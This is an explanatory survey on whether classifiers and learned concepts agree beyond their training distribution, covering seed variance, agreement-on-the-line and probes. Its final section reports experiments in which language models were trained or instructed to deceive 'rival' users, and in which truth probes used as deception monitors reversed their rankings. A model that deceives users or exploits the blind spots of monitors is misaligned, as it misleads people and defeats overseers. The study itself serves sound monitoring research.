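# Whether learned concepts agree beyond the training distribution

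## The question, and why matching data cannot answer it

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label, usually yes or no, to each input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a tissue scan. In machine learning, engineers train a classifier by adjusting a program until its answers match the labels on a set of examples, then test it on more examples from the same source. A concept is what people take a classifier to pick out, such as "dog" or "true statement". The concept's extension is the set of all possible inputs to which it applies, including inputs that nobody will ever meet.

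Training covers only part of that set. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training inputs came, and its support is the set of inputs to which it gives some probability. Two concepts can therefore agree on every input in the support and still have different extensions. If two classifiers have given the same answer on every input checked so far, what reason is there to expect them to agree on the next one, especially if it comes from a different distribution?

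### Three kinds of pair

If the pair are two neural networks, anyone who has both can run them on as many inputs as they like and compare the answers without knowing which are right. This is useful because correct labels from a new setting are often very expensive, while unlabelled inputs are much easier to get, as Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line*.

The two things being compared may also be a probe and the property it is named after. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output) to detect a property, such as whether a picture contains a horse. We can run the probe whenever we like, but somebody has to look at the picture to check whether it does contain a horse. For a property such as deception, it may be unclear where to look.

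The pair can also be a machine and a person. The machine can answer a million queries overnight, but the person can answer only a few hundred, has to be paid, and may have no settled opinion about the strange cases, which matter most here.

### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate of two classifiers f and g is the share of inputs from a named distribution Q on which they give the same label:

$$\mathrm{Agr}_Q(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=g(x)\}\big]$$

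The indicator inside the brackets is 1 when the two labels match and 0 when they differ, and the expected value averages it over inputs drawn from Q. If g is a perfect classifier, the agreement rate is the accuracy of f.

The agreement rate in this formula depends on the input distribution Q. The same two classifiers can agree 100% of the time on one distribution and 0% on another, so "these two classifiers agree 99% of the time" has no definite meaning unless Q is specified.

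Many probes output a score and let the user pick the cut-off between yes and no. Researchers often report AUROC for these probes, which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, the ranking is right in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank negatives above positives. AUROC depends on the choice of inputs, just as the agreement rate does.

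### Familiar inputs in new proportions, and new inputs

A distribution shift is any change in the inputs between training and use. Some shifts only change how often familiar inputs occur. Others introduce inputs outside the support of the training distribution, which are much harder to reason about from the training data.

*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) trains a network on randomly generated functions whose random ingredients are drawn from the interval from −1 to 1. Drawing them from 0 to 1 at test time changes only how often each value occurs. Drawing them from 0 to 2 puts half of the individual draws outside the training range, and drawing them from 1 to 2 puts practically all of them outside it. The paper's theoretical guarantees assume that the test support lies inside the training support.

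If a shift stays inside the support of the training distribution, we can limit how much f and g disagree after it. Suppose they disagree on a share ε of the training distribution, and no input becomes more than W times as common in use as it was in training. Then they disagree on at most Wε of the new inputs. For example, if they disagree on 1% of the training distribution and no input becomes more than ten times as common, they disagree on at most 10% of the new inputs. If ε is zero, their disagreement stays at zero however the proportions change.

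The same logic underlies importance weighting, a method that weights each training example by how common it will be in use. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that the weighted training loss equals the true loss in use whenever the training support covers the test support. (They define support over pairs of input and label, which is slightly stricter than the definition above.) When the test support extends beyond the training support, the weighted loss is always too low, because it leaves out the part that training never reached. No choice of weights can fix this, because there are no training examples in that part to weight. In one demonstration, they trained on the left half of a two-by-two grid of coloured points and tested on the whole grid. Importance weighting did well in one version of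 the task and failed completely in another, and an observer could not have worked out from the left half which version it was.

Real datasets rarely indicate what their support is. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests built from practical cases, separates the two situations by the source of the data. In its online comments, the demographic groups stay the same but their proportions change. In its medical images, training uses some hospitals and testing uses another. A new hospital may still lie partly inside the support, since some of its images may look just like the old ones. Fang and colleagues warn that existing statistical tests can detect that a distribution has changed but are poor at detecting whether its support has. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, states that once the supports differ, guarantees from the training source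 alone are impossible without additional assumptions.

### Counting the classifiers that fit

A small example shows why. Describe objects by three yes/no features: is it black, does it bark, is it wet? That makes 2³ = 8 possible objects. Somebody labels four of them. A classifier fits the data if it gives those four their labels, and it is free to say either yes or no to each of the other four, so 2⁴ = 16 classifiers fit. (Learning theorists call such a set of survivors a version space.)

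If we draw two of the 16 independently and uniformly at random, they agree on any one unlabelled object with probability 1/2, and on all four with probability 1/16. Their agreement rate is 1 on the labelled objects, and it averages 1/2 on the unlabelled ones and 3/4 over all eight.

Checking some of the unlabelled objects does not help predict agreement on the rest. If the two agree on three of the four unlabelled objects, the chance that they agree on the last one is still 1/2. Using more features and labels does not help either. Twenty features give 1,048,576 objects, so a million labels would leave 48,576 unlabelled, and the chance of agreement on each would still be 1/2.

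*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version of this example with eight bowls of oatmeal. Six are labelled, and four classifiers fit those labels. The paper compares a learner's choice with the truth, whereas the example above compares two classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same. Averaged over all the truths that fit the labels, every learner is wrong on half of the unseen bowls. This is a simple case of the "no free lunch" theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s.

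The 1/2 comes from giving every classifier the same chance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress that this is itself an assumption, and one unusually unfavorable to learning, since it describes a world in which nobody can learn anything from any number of examples. It would therefore be a mistake to read the 1/2 as a forecast. They keep a weaker claim, which I think is the right one to use from here on...

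no algorithm that works from data alone does well in every situation where some other such algorithm would. Every learner has to lean some way before the data arrive, and researchers call this lean its inductive bias.

So the fact that two classifiers fit the same data gives no reason by itself to expect them to agree on unseen inputs. That expectation requires an added assumption about which of the classifiers that fit the data training is likely to produce. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this dependence as an inner product, which measures how closely two lists of numbers line up. A learner does well outside its training set to the extent that its guesses line up with the rules that actually produce the labels.

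Simplicity is the popular candidate. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for a universal bias towards rules with short descriptions, and offer an algorithm that performs well on all compressible problems under what they consider reasonable assumptions. But a taste for simple rules does not always single one out. Suppose the labels fell as follows, with each row covering a wet object and a dry one:

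| Objects | Label | Rule "it is black" | Rule "it barks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| black, barking | yes | yes | yes |
| not black, silent | no | no | no |
| black, silent | none | yes | no |
| not black, barking | none | no | yes |

Exactly two single-feature rules fit the training data. They are about equally simple and disagree on every unlabelled object, so the assumption lowers agreement from 1/2 to 0. A label on any of the four remaining objects would rule out one of them. If barking is the intended concept, blackness is a shortcut, a feature that matches the concept on the training data but differs from it elsewhere.

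Trained networks do not behave like random draws from the classifiers that fit the data. Baek and colleagues compared hundreds of them on more than 20 benchmarks and found that, on many shifts, a pair's agreement on shifted data is an almost perfectly linear function of its agreement on familiar data. On the images from a new hospital, however, agreement on familiar data accounted for only about 23% of the variation. The pattern is therefore useful, but it depends on the particular networks and the particular shift, so researchers have to check it each time.

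Probes come closer to the toy example. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on an image network for 148 concepts, using 50 pictures with each concept and 50 without it. The activations had so many dimensions that a probe could separate the training pictures perfectly for every concept, and the optimization method partly determined which perfect solution training produced. They then trained probes to detect the wrong thing. For "horse", they collected horseless pictures that the ordinary probe had mistaken for horses, and trained a new probe to detect those. Across the 148 concepts, the probes trained without any examples of their concept averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

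The seven-point gap suggests that the ordinary probes learned more than the correlates. Still, most of their success above chance was possible without any horses, and the test pictures came from the same collection, where the correlates still held. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites recent findings that probes that do well on familiar data can generalize unevenly beyond it.

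### Small black dogs and black rocks

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the same problem from the perspective of the person who supplies the examples. In *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* he imagines people who grew up where all dogs were small and black, and nothing else was small and black. They could tell dogs from everything else by asking "Is it small and black?" If they then went elsewhere and found black rocks and white poodles, this test would count the rocks as dogs and exclude the poodles.

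Armstrong calls such a test a distinction. It only separates members from non-members within one environment. He contrasts it with a definition by examples, or ostensive definition, where someone points at dogs and the audience extends the category in a natural way. The distinction and the definition have exactly the same members in the first environment, so no test there can tell them apart, but they can diverge when extended to a larger environment. According to Armstrong, neural networks typically learn and extend a distinction when their makers wanted them to extend the definition.

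Armstrong presumes that the examples have a single natural extension, though he concedes that there could be many candidates. This is another form of the assumption added in the counting example. He suggests that people might get it from prior knowledge. Nobody learns "dog" from dogs alone, because a child already knows that animals move, persist through time and look different from behind. That knowledge is a plausible source of bias towards "it barks" over "it is black", but we would still need to explain how the child extended "animal".

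Extending a concept in steps can also give a different result from extending it all at once. In the example of small black dogs, the next environment might add only wolves and Saint Bernards. The natural extension might then include the wolves or exclude the Saint Bernards. If people settle on either result and then meet every kind of dog and other animal, they may end with "dogs and wolves" or "small dogs", whereas extending directly from the original examples would have given "dogs". One reader who commented on the post found the general claim plausible but the dog example unconvincing, and the example is hypothetical and untested. If the claim is right, a machine and a person could start from the same examples, extend concepts in the same way, and still end with different concepts because they encountered new cases in a different order.

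Sometimes there is no single right answer for the machine to match. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong observes that some old concepts have one modern successor and others have several. "Temperature", for example, now has a precise meaning in physics and a separate meaning in the study of how warmth feels.

He also suggests using unlabelled images to find out which questions need asking. Suppose each image in a dataset shows one handwritten digit above another, and both are zeros or both are ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit would be enough to classify the images. Unlabelled images with a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can differ, while images of digits with mismatched halves would suggest dividing the features differently. The unlabelled images don't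 reveal which feature the person meant, but they narrow down what to ask.

This difficulty is familiar in philosophy. In Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction, past observations always fit several incompatible patterns. Saul Kripke's invented operation "quus" matches addition on every sum a person has worked out so far but differs on others. The nine cases begin with divergences that researchers have observed, then cover methods for provoking, bounding or ruling out disagreement, and end with pairs that may give the same answers everywhere yet differ in how they work or what they mean.

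## Networks retrained from different random seeds

The simplest comparison is between two networks that have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random seed. The seed is the number that starts the training program's random number generator, and it determines details such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Engineers usually have no reason to prefer one seed to another. If the two networks give different answers on new inputs, the architecture and training data did not fully determine those answers.

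### Equal on held-out data, unequal elsewhere

The best-known demonstration is by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many classifiers that do about equally well on held-out data, which is data from the training distribution that wasn't used in training. The set of such classifiers is like a version space, except that its members need not fit every label.

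They retrain a network several times, changing only the seed or some equally arbitrary choice, and check that the copies score about the same on held-out data. They then run every copy on a stress test, a set of inputs chosen to probe a behaviour that matters in use. They compare the spread of stress-test scores with the spread on held-out data, and check whether the held-out scores predict the stress-test scores and whether chance could explain the differences.

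Copies that fail in different ways are evidence of underspecification, meaning that the same training could have produced different solutions. A fall in average accuracy is not enough to show this, because it could also occur if the training data favored a shortcut, in which case every copy should learn the shortcut and fail in the same way.

The image study used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on the ImageNet photo collection. It also used 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already trained on 300 million other images and was then fine-tuned, meaning trained a little further on a new task. The stress tests were ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, and damaged versions of the ImageNet photos. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

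| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, contrast altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The retrained copies' scores varied more than ten times as much on some kinds of damaged photos as on clean ones, and a copy's score on clean photos barely predicted its score on damaged ones.

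The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but two copies gave different labels to 50.9% of its photos on average, compared with 16.0% of the ImageNet photos. Part of that gap comes from the choice of objects, because the copies already disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet photos that show the same classes as ObjectNet. They could disagree so often on ObjectNet because they were usually wrong and there were many possible wrong labels. If there were only two labels, two networks could disagree only on photos that exactly one of them labeled correctly.

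The medical studies each trained ten networks from different random seeds. In one study, the networks detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their AUROC varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two of the networks had almost the same calibration (the match between a stated probability and the actual frequency of disease) on all four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one. There were only 287 images from the new camera type, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test that accounted for the smaller sample still gave a p-value of 0.007.

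The skin-condition networks are weaker evidence. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. This was most noticeable in two skin types, but chance could easily explain it in one (p = 0.29) and less easily in the other (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory, and one p-value of 0.03 among several comparisons is weak evidence of a real difference.

### A hundred copies of BERT

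A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had found a much wider spread on a language task. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

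On ordinary held-out sentences, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then used a test that a copy fails if it takes the shortcut of answering "yes, it follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%.

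The correct answer to all of these swapped pairs is no. The worst copy answered yes to every pair and the best answered no to 66.2% of them, so the two copies disagreed on 66.2% of the pairs.

The copies also seem to fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that uses syntax with some success and another that treats a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. It cites work which found that the networks' weights split the same way. One can move from one network's weights to another's without passing through weights that do badly on the training task if both networks are in the same group, but not if they are in different groups.

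### Newer models

Seeds still affect results in work from 2025 and 2026, though most of the models retrained from scratch are small. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new seeds at each of five sizes of the Pythia language models, up to 410 million parameters, making ten seeds per size with the original runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that on some tasks, including handling sequences longer than any in training, the scores of different seeds fall into two clusters instead of spreading around an average. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied ten seeds per size of Pythia and traced sudden gains to when a model learns the attention pattern that a task needs, meaning which earlier words it draws on.

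The seed can also affect safety measurements. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-1B, a small model from Meta, five times with the same data and settings. In the most extreme case, its harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that retraining with a new seed changed a model's score by about twice the usual margin of error for a 1,000-question test, which was 3.4 points either way.

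Some of the variation in test error between seeds comes from which examples happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each and separated this effect from real differences between the networks. For the smaller BERT, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across seeds, but the paper estimated that an unlimited test set would reduce this to 0.21. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation came from real differences between the networks. These figures don't measure agreement, because two networks can have the same error rate but make different errors.

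Larger models may agree more across seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models trained from different seeds differ in the probabilities they assign to the next token. During training, the models first converge, then diverge sharply, then slowly converge again, though the smaller ones never complete that last phase. Convergence was faster and more reliable for common words than for rare ones. This is mildly encouraging for large models, but it concerns average behaviour on text, and whether learned concepts agree is hardest to settle for rare inputs. Training a frontier model ten times would be extremely expensive, so claims about the largest models rest mostly on extrapolation.

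### Counting disagreements on unlabelled inputs

Suppose two networks disagree on a share p of some distribution of unlabelled inputs. The chance that n independent draws show no disagreement at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 3,000 draws show none, the values of p that would make this outcome at least 5% likely satisfy

$$(1-p)^{3000} \ge 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \le 1-0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

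The disagreement rate is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one experiment in twenty would find no disagreements. For other sample sizes n, the upper bound when no disagreements are found is about 3/n.

The draws have to be independent, and 3,000 patches cut from six tissue slides are equivalent to far fewer than 3,000 independent draws. The pair of networks also has to be chosen in advance. A hundred networks form 4,950 pairs, and someone who searches them for a pair with no disagreements will sometimes find one by luck. The simplest correction for this gives a bound of about 0.38% that holds for all 4,950 pairs at once.

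The bound applies only to the distribution the inputs were drawn from. If a kind of input makes up one millionth of that distribution, the chance that 3,000 draws include even one example is 0.3%, so the networks could disagree on every such input and the test would almost certainly miss it. If that kind of input later becomes common, the bound no longer applies. Drawing inputs uniformly from a whole region still gives a bound for only one distribution, the uniform one. The bound also covers only one pair of networks, and a worst-case bound over every classifier that fits the data requires other methods.

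### When disagreement equals error

Agreement between networks can sometimes indicate how often they are right. Baek and colleagues describe an earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues that, on familiar data, the disagreement rate of two networks trained from different seeds closely tracks their test error, provided that the collection of networks is well calibrated.

Calibration here concerns votes. Take all the inputs that 70% of the networks call a dog and 30% call a cat. The collection is calibrated on them if 70% really are dogs and 30% cats. A randomly chosen network is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and two randomly chosen networks agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. In general, if a share q_k of the networks votes for label k, and a share π_k of such inputs really has that label, then

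$$\text{agreement}=\sum_k q_k^2, \qquad \text{accuracy}=\sum_k q_k\,\pi_k$$

and the two are equal when each q_k equals π_k. Suppose instead that every network votes "dog" on a group of inputs of which only 60% are dogs. Agreement is then 100% and accuracy is 60%.

Figures from D'Amour and colleagues and from McCoy and colleagues allow a check.

| Networks and test | Average disagreement | Average error |
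|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 16.0% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 74.1% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 6.4% | 13.8% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 25.3% | 48.0% |
| BERT, ordinary sentences | 6.9% | about 16% |

Disagreement underestimates error in every row. It is about two thirds of the error for ResNet-50, which was trained from scratch, and about half for the fine-tuned networks, which shared their pretrained weights. Networks with more in common seem to make more of the same mistakes, though these networks differ in other ways too. Checking calibration on a new distribution would also require labels from it, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

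### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek and colleagues discovered a pattern called agreement-on-the-line. It does not require agreement to equal accuracy, only that a shift affect both in the same way. They plot each network as a point, with accuracy on familiar data on the horizontal axis and accuracy on shifted data on the vertical axis. On the same graph they plot each pair of networks, using agreement in place of accuracy. On many shifts, both sets of points fall on nearly the same straight line.

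The axes use the probit scale Φ⁻¹, which turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve and so stretches the region near 100%. The line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar})+b$$

with slope a and intercept b. The agreement points need no labels from the shifted data, so we can fit a and b to them. We then put a network's accuracy on familiar data, which we can measure, into the same equation to get its accuracy on shifted data.

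CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1 is a newer version whose makers tried to repeat the original collection method. The agreement line between the two has slope 0.857 and intercept −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a probit value of 1.645, so the line gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 ≈ 1.205, which converts back to an accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%. Across the datasets where the pattern held, Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most two percentage points.

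The pattern failed on two of the eight shifts examined most closely. On tissue images from a new hospital, the accuracy points were about as scattered as the agreement points. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, agreement on familiar data explained 42% of the variation in agreement on shifted data, and the slope was 0.41 for agreement and 0.70 for accuracy. A poor fit among the agreement points is a warning that can be detected without labels. But the link between a good agreement line and a good accuracy line has only been observed and is not guaranteed.

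In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method ranks networks in the right order of accuracy on 29 shifted datasets. They scored it by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one. The method scored 0.996 on a re-collected version of ImageNet and passed 0.7, their threshold for calling a method effective, on 20 of the 29 datasets. It scored −0.637 on the tissue images and −0.530 on chest X-rays of ill women, the group they expected to be hardest, so on both it tended to rank the worse networks higher.

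How much fine-tuned copies of a model agree depends partly on what changing "the seed" changes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model and varied one source of randomness at a time. When the copies differed only in the order of their training data, or in which portion of the data they saw, they agreed too much on shifted inputs, so estimates from the agreement line understated the drop in accuracy. Using different random starting weights for the final layer corrected much of this problem. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error of the estimate, as a percentage of the true accuracy, was 14.6% with random final layers and 37.0% with reordered data.

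### A theory of agreement between independently trained models

In *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that some common training methods produce models that nearly agree, even when two models are trained separately on independent samples from the same distribution. They measure disagreement as the average squared difference between the two models' numerical outputs.

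The proof compares both models with their average, which nobody has to build. Let MSE be a model's mean squared error and let f̄ be the average of f₁ and f₂. Then

$$D(f_1,f_2)=2\big(\mathrm{MSE}(f_1)+\mathrm{MSE}(f_2)-2\,\mathrm{MSE}(\bar f)\big)$$

Suppose the true value for an input is 1 and the models output 0.2 and 0.6. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16. The average of the two outputs, 0.4, has a squared error of 0.36. The formula gives 2 × (0.64 + 0.16 − 0.72) = 0.16, which is the squared difference between 0.2 and 0.6.

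If two models disagree a lot, averaging their outputs reduces the error a lot. The average of two neural networks of size n is itself a network of size 2n. So if the best network of size 2n is hardly better than the best of size n, averaging cannot help much. Any two networks of size n that come close to the best must then nearly agree, even if their weights are completely different. For stacking, a method that combines the outputs of k separately trained models, the expected disagreement is at most four times the drop in error from doubling k. If doubling k would lower the error from 0.100 to 0.095, the expected disagreement is at most 0.02.

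The guarantee requires training to come close to the lowest error possible at the given size. For neural networks, the theorem assumes that training, including a search over architectures, achieves this. The guarantee also applies to numerical outputs, so two models with close scores can still assign opposite labels, for example when they score an input 0.49 and 0.51 and the cut-off is 0.5.

D averages over the training distribution, so the bound Wε from the previous section also applies to shifts within that distribution's support. The theorem doesn't limit disagreement outside the support. The ResNet-50 and BERT results don't contradict the theorem, because the large disagreements appeared on shifted inputs.

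### Agreeing and being wrong together

The theory of Eaton and colleagues holds even when the models are inaccurate. In one of their examples, almost every model available for stacking is useless and a very rare one is perfect. Two people who each stack a small number of models will almost certainly both miss the perfect one, so their results will agree closely but be badly wrong.

The 100 copies of BERT gave nearly the same answers on some types of sentence. One part of the test paired a passive sentence, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", with "The senators helped the managers". No copy scored above 4%, and the mean was 1%. Two copies with 1% accuracy can disagree on at most 2% of these sentences, so an average pair agreed on roughly 98% or more, nearly always on the wrong answer. Retraining exposed the word-overlap shortcut on the swapped sentences because some copies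 had partly avoided it. No copy avoided it on the passive sentences, so comparing copies there would have revealed almost no sign of it.

D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so a retrained copy would probably use it too. In practice the network would be used before any doctor had marked the lesion, so neither copy would have the ink to rely on.

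Yu and colleagues found further evidence in a collection of celebrity portraits where most blond people are women. Networks trained on it tend to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. On the blond men, the rank correlation for the agreement method was only 0.162. To check whether small subgroups were the problem, they tested the method separately on seven object categories from another dataset, which had no strong shortcut. The correlations ranged from 0.677 to 0.916, which suggests that the low correlation on blond men came mostly from the shortcut rather than from the use of a subgroup.

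*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) considers a learner that picks at random among the concepts that fit its labels. Suppose two concepts both fit those labels and either could be the true one. The learner behaves identically in both cases, but its accuracy can differ greatly between them, so querying it on more unlabelled inputs would not show how accurate it is.

The number of fresh labelled examples needed to estimate a network's accuracy does not depend on how complicated the network is. By a standard bound, about 740 random examples are enough to estimate accuracy on their distribution to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Detecting a failure as complete as the one on passive sentences takes far fewer, and ten labelled passive sentences would very probably have revealed it.

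## A truth probe that may be reading the answer instead

Ten labelled sentences can expose a failure only if they are the right kind of sentences. Probes for truth and lying in language models show how easy it is to choose badly.

Developers would like to use truth probes as lie detectors. They train a probe on a model's activations to tell true answers from false ones, then monitor its score while the model works. Often the training examples all come from situations where the model should answer truthfully. The true answer is then also the answer the model is supposed to give, so the probe could have learned to detect either.

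*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can push the probe's AUROC below 0.5 when the model later deceives someone, even if the truth remains easy to read from the activations. An AUROC below 0.5 is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

### The secret-bit game

In the experiment, the model's instructions state a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The user also supplies a new code on each trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model replies with one letter. Changing the code keeps the meaning of the answer separate from the letter the model is about to print.

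| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose we fit a probe only on ally trials, where the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Labeling the trials with either one gives the same probe, so we can't tell from these trials whether it is a truth probe or an answer probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two candidate labels perfect aliasing.

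The two readings agree on every ally trial, just as "it is black" and "it barks" matched on all the labelled objects in the earlier toy example, but they disagree on every rival trial. Neither a million more ally trials nor a new random seed would help to choose between them, because the labels fit both readings.

### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

Let x₁ be a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, x₀ a random rival trial whose true bit is 0, and s the probe's score. Then

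$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}=P\big(s(x_1)>s(x_0)\big), \qquad \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{answer}}=P\big(s(x_0)>s(x_1)\big)$$

The second expression reverses the order because the prescribed answer to a rival is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0. Any pair of trials satisfies one of the two orders (a tie counts as half for each), so the two AUROCs sum to 1.

For example, suppose two rival trials with a true bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. The trial with a true bit of 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

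Jayabahu checked the sum in 751 combinations of a trained model and a layer, and it never differed from 1 by more than rounding error. Since the result follows from the labels, this only confirms that the code works. But the fixed sum does change how to read a low score. A probe that had lost all information about the bit would score about 0.5, so a score near 0 means the probe ranks the trials almost perfectly, but in reverse.

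### Scores on the rival trials

The main test used Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. Jayabahu trained it by giving 1 point for telling an ally the truth, 1.5 points for deceiving a rival, and penalties for the opposite behaviour. In the evaluation, the trained model answered falsely on every trial with a rival. The probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activations just before the model answers.

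At the final layer, the ally-fitted probe averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials across three training seeds. A second probe reading the same activations scored 1.000 with all three seeds. Jayabahu had fitted this one on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label.

The true bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival. Fitting the probe on both roles rules out the possibility that it reads only the prescribed answer, or a weighted sum of that answer and the user's role, because neither can reproduce this pattern. So the activations must contain something more about the bit, in a form that a linear probe can read.

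The table gives the AUROC for the true bit on rival trials, at the final layer, in six of the models.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Probe fitted on both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
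| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models never learned the game. They gave every rival the same value, which was false about half the time, yet their probes fitted on allies still ranked the true bit fairly well. Perfect aliasing therefore doesn't force a probe to track the prescribed answer, but the fitting labels can't show whether it will track that answer or the true bit elsewhere.

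The outcome can also change between layers of the same model. In a typical run of the reward-trained Gemma, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials correctly in earlier layers, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and stayed at 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. Jayabahu tested whether how often a model deceived rivals or how confident its answers were could predict the reversal, but neither did so across models.

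### Two probes that pass the same test

A second experiment comes closer to comparing two classifiers directly. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, without changing the model. Jayabahu fitted one "frozen" probe on ally trials under a reference wording and reused it for the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu also fitted a new probe on the ally trials of each wording.

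Under one wording, the frozen probe and the new one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so they agreed on all of them. On a shared set of rival trials, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the new one 0.080. The score is how often a probe correctly orders a pair of trials, one whose bit is 1 and one whose bit is 0. The two probes must therefore have ordered at least 90.6% of the rival pairs differently.

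Across the 14 wordings, the refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, and the frozen probe between 0.875 and 1.000. Most of the spread in the refitted probes' scores came from the refitting, but someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that certain instructions made the model hide the truth.

### Limits of the perfect score

The probe fitted on both roles had 700 examples, while the ally-fitted one had roughly 350. Jayabahu did not compare them with equal numbers of examples, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Each score is also based on only about 150 rival trials, and Jayabahu did not keep the exact counts needed for confidence intervals.

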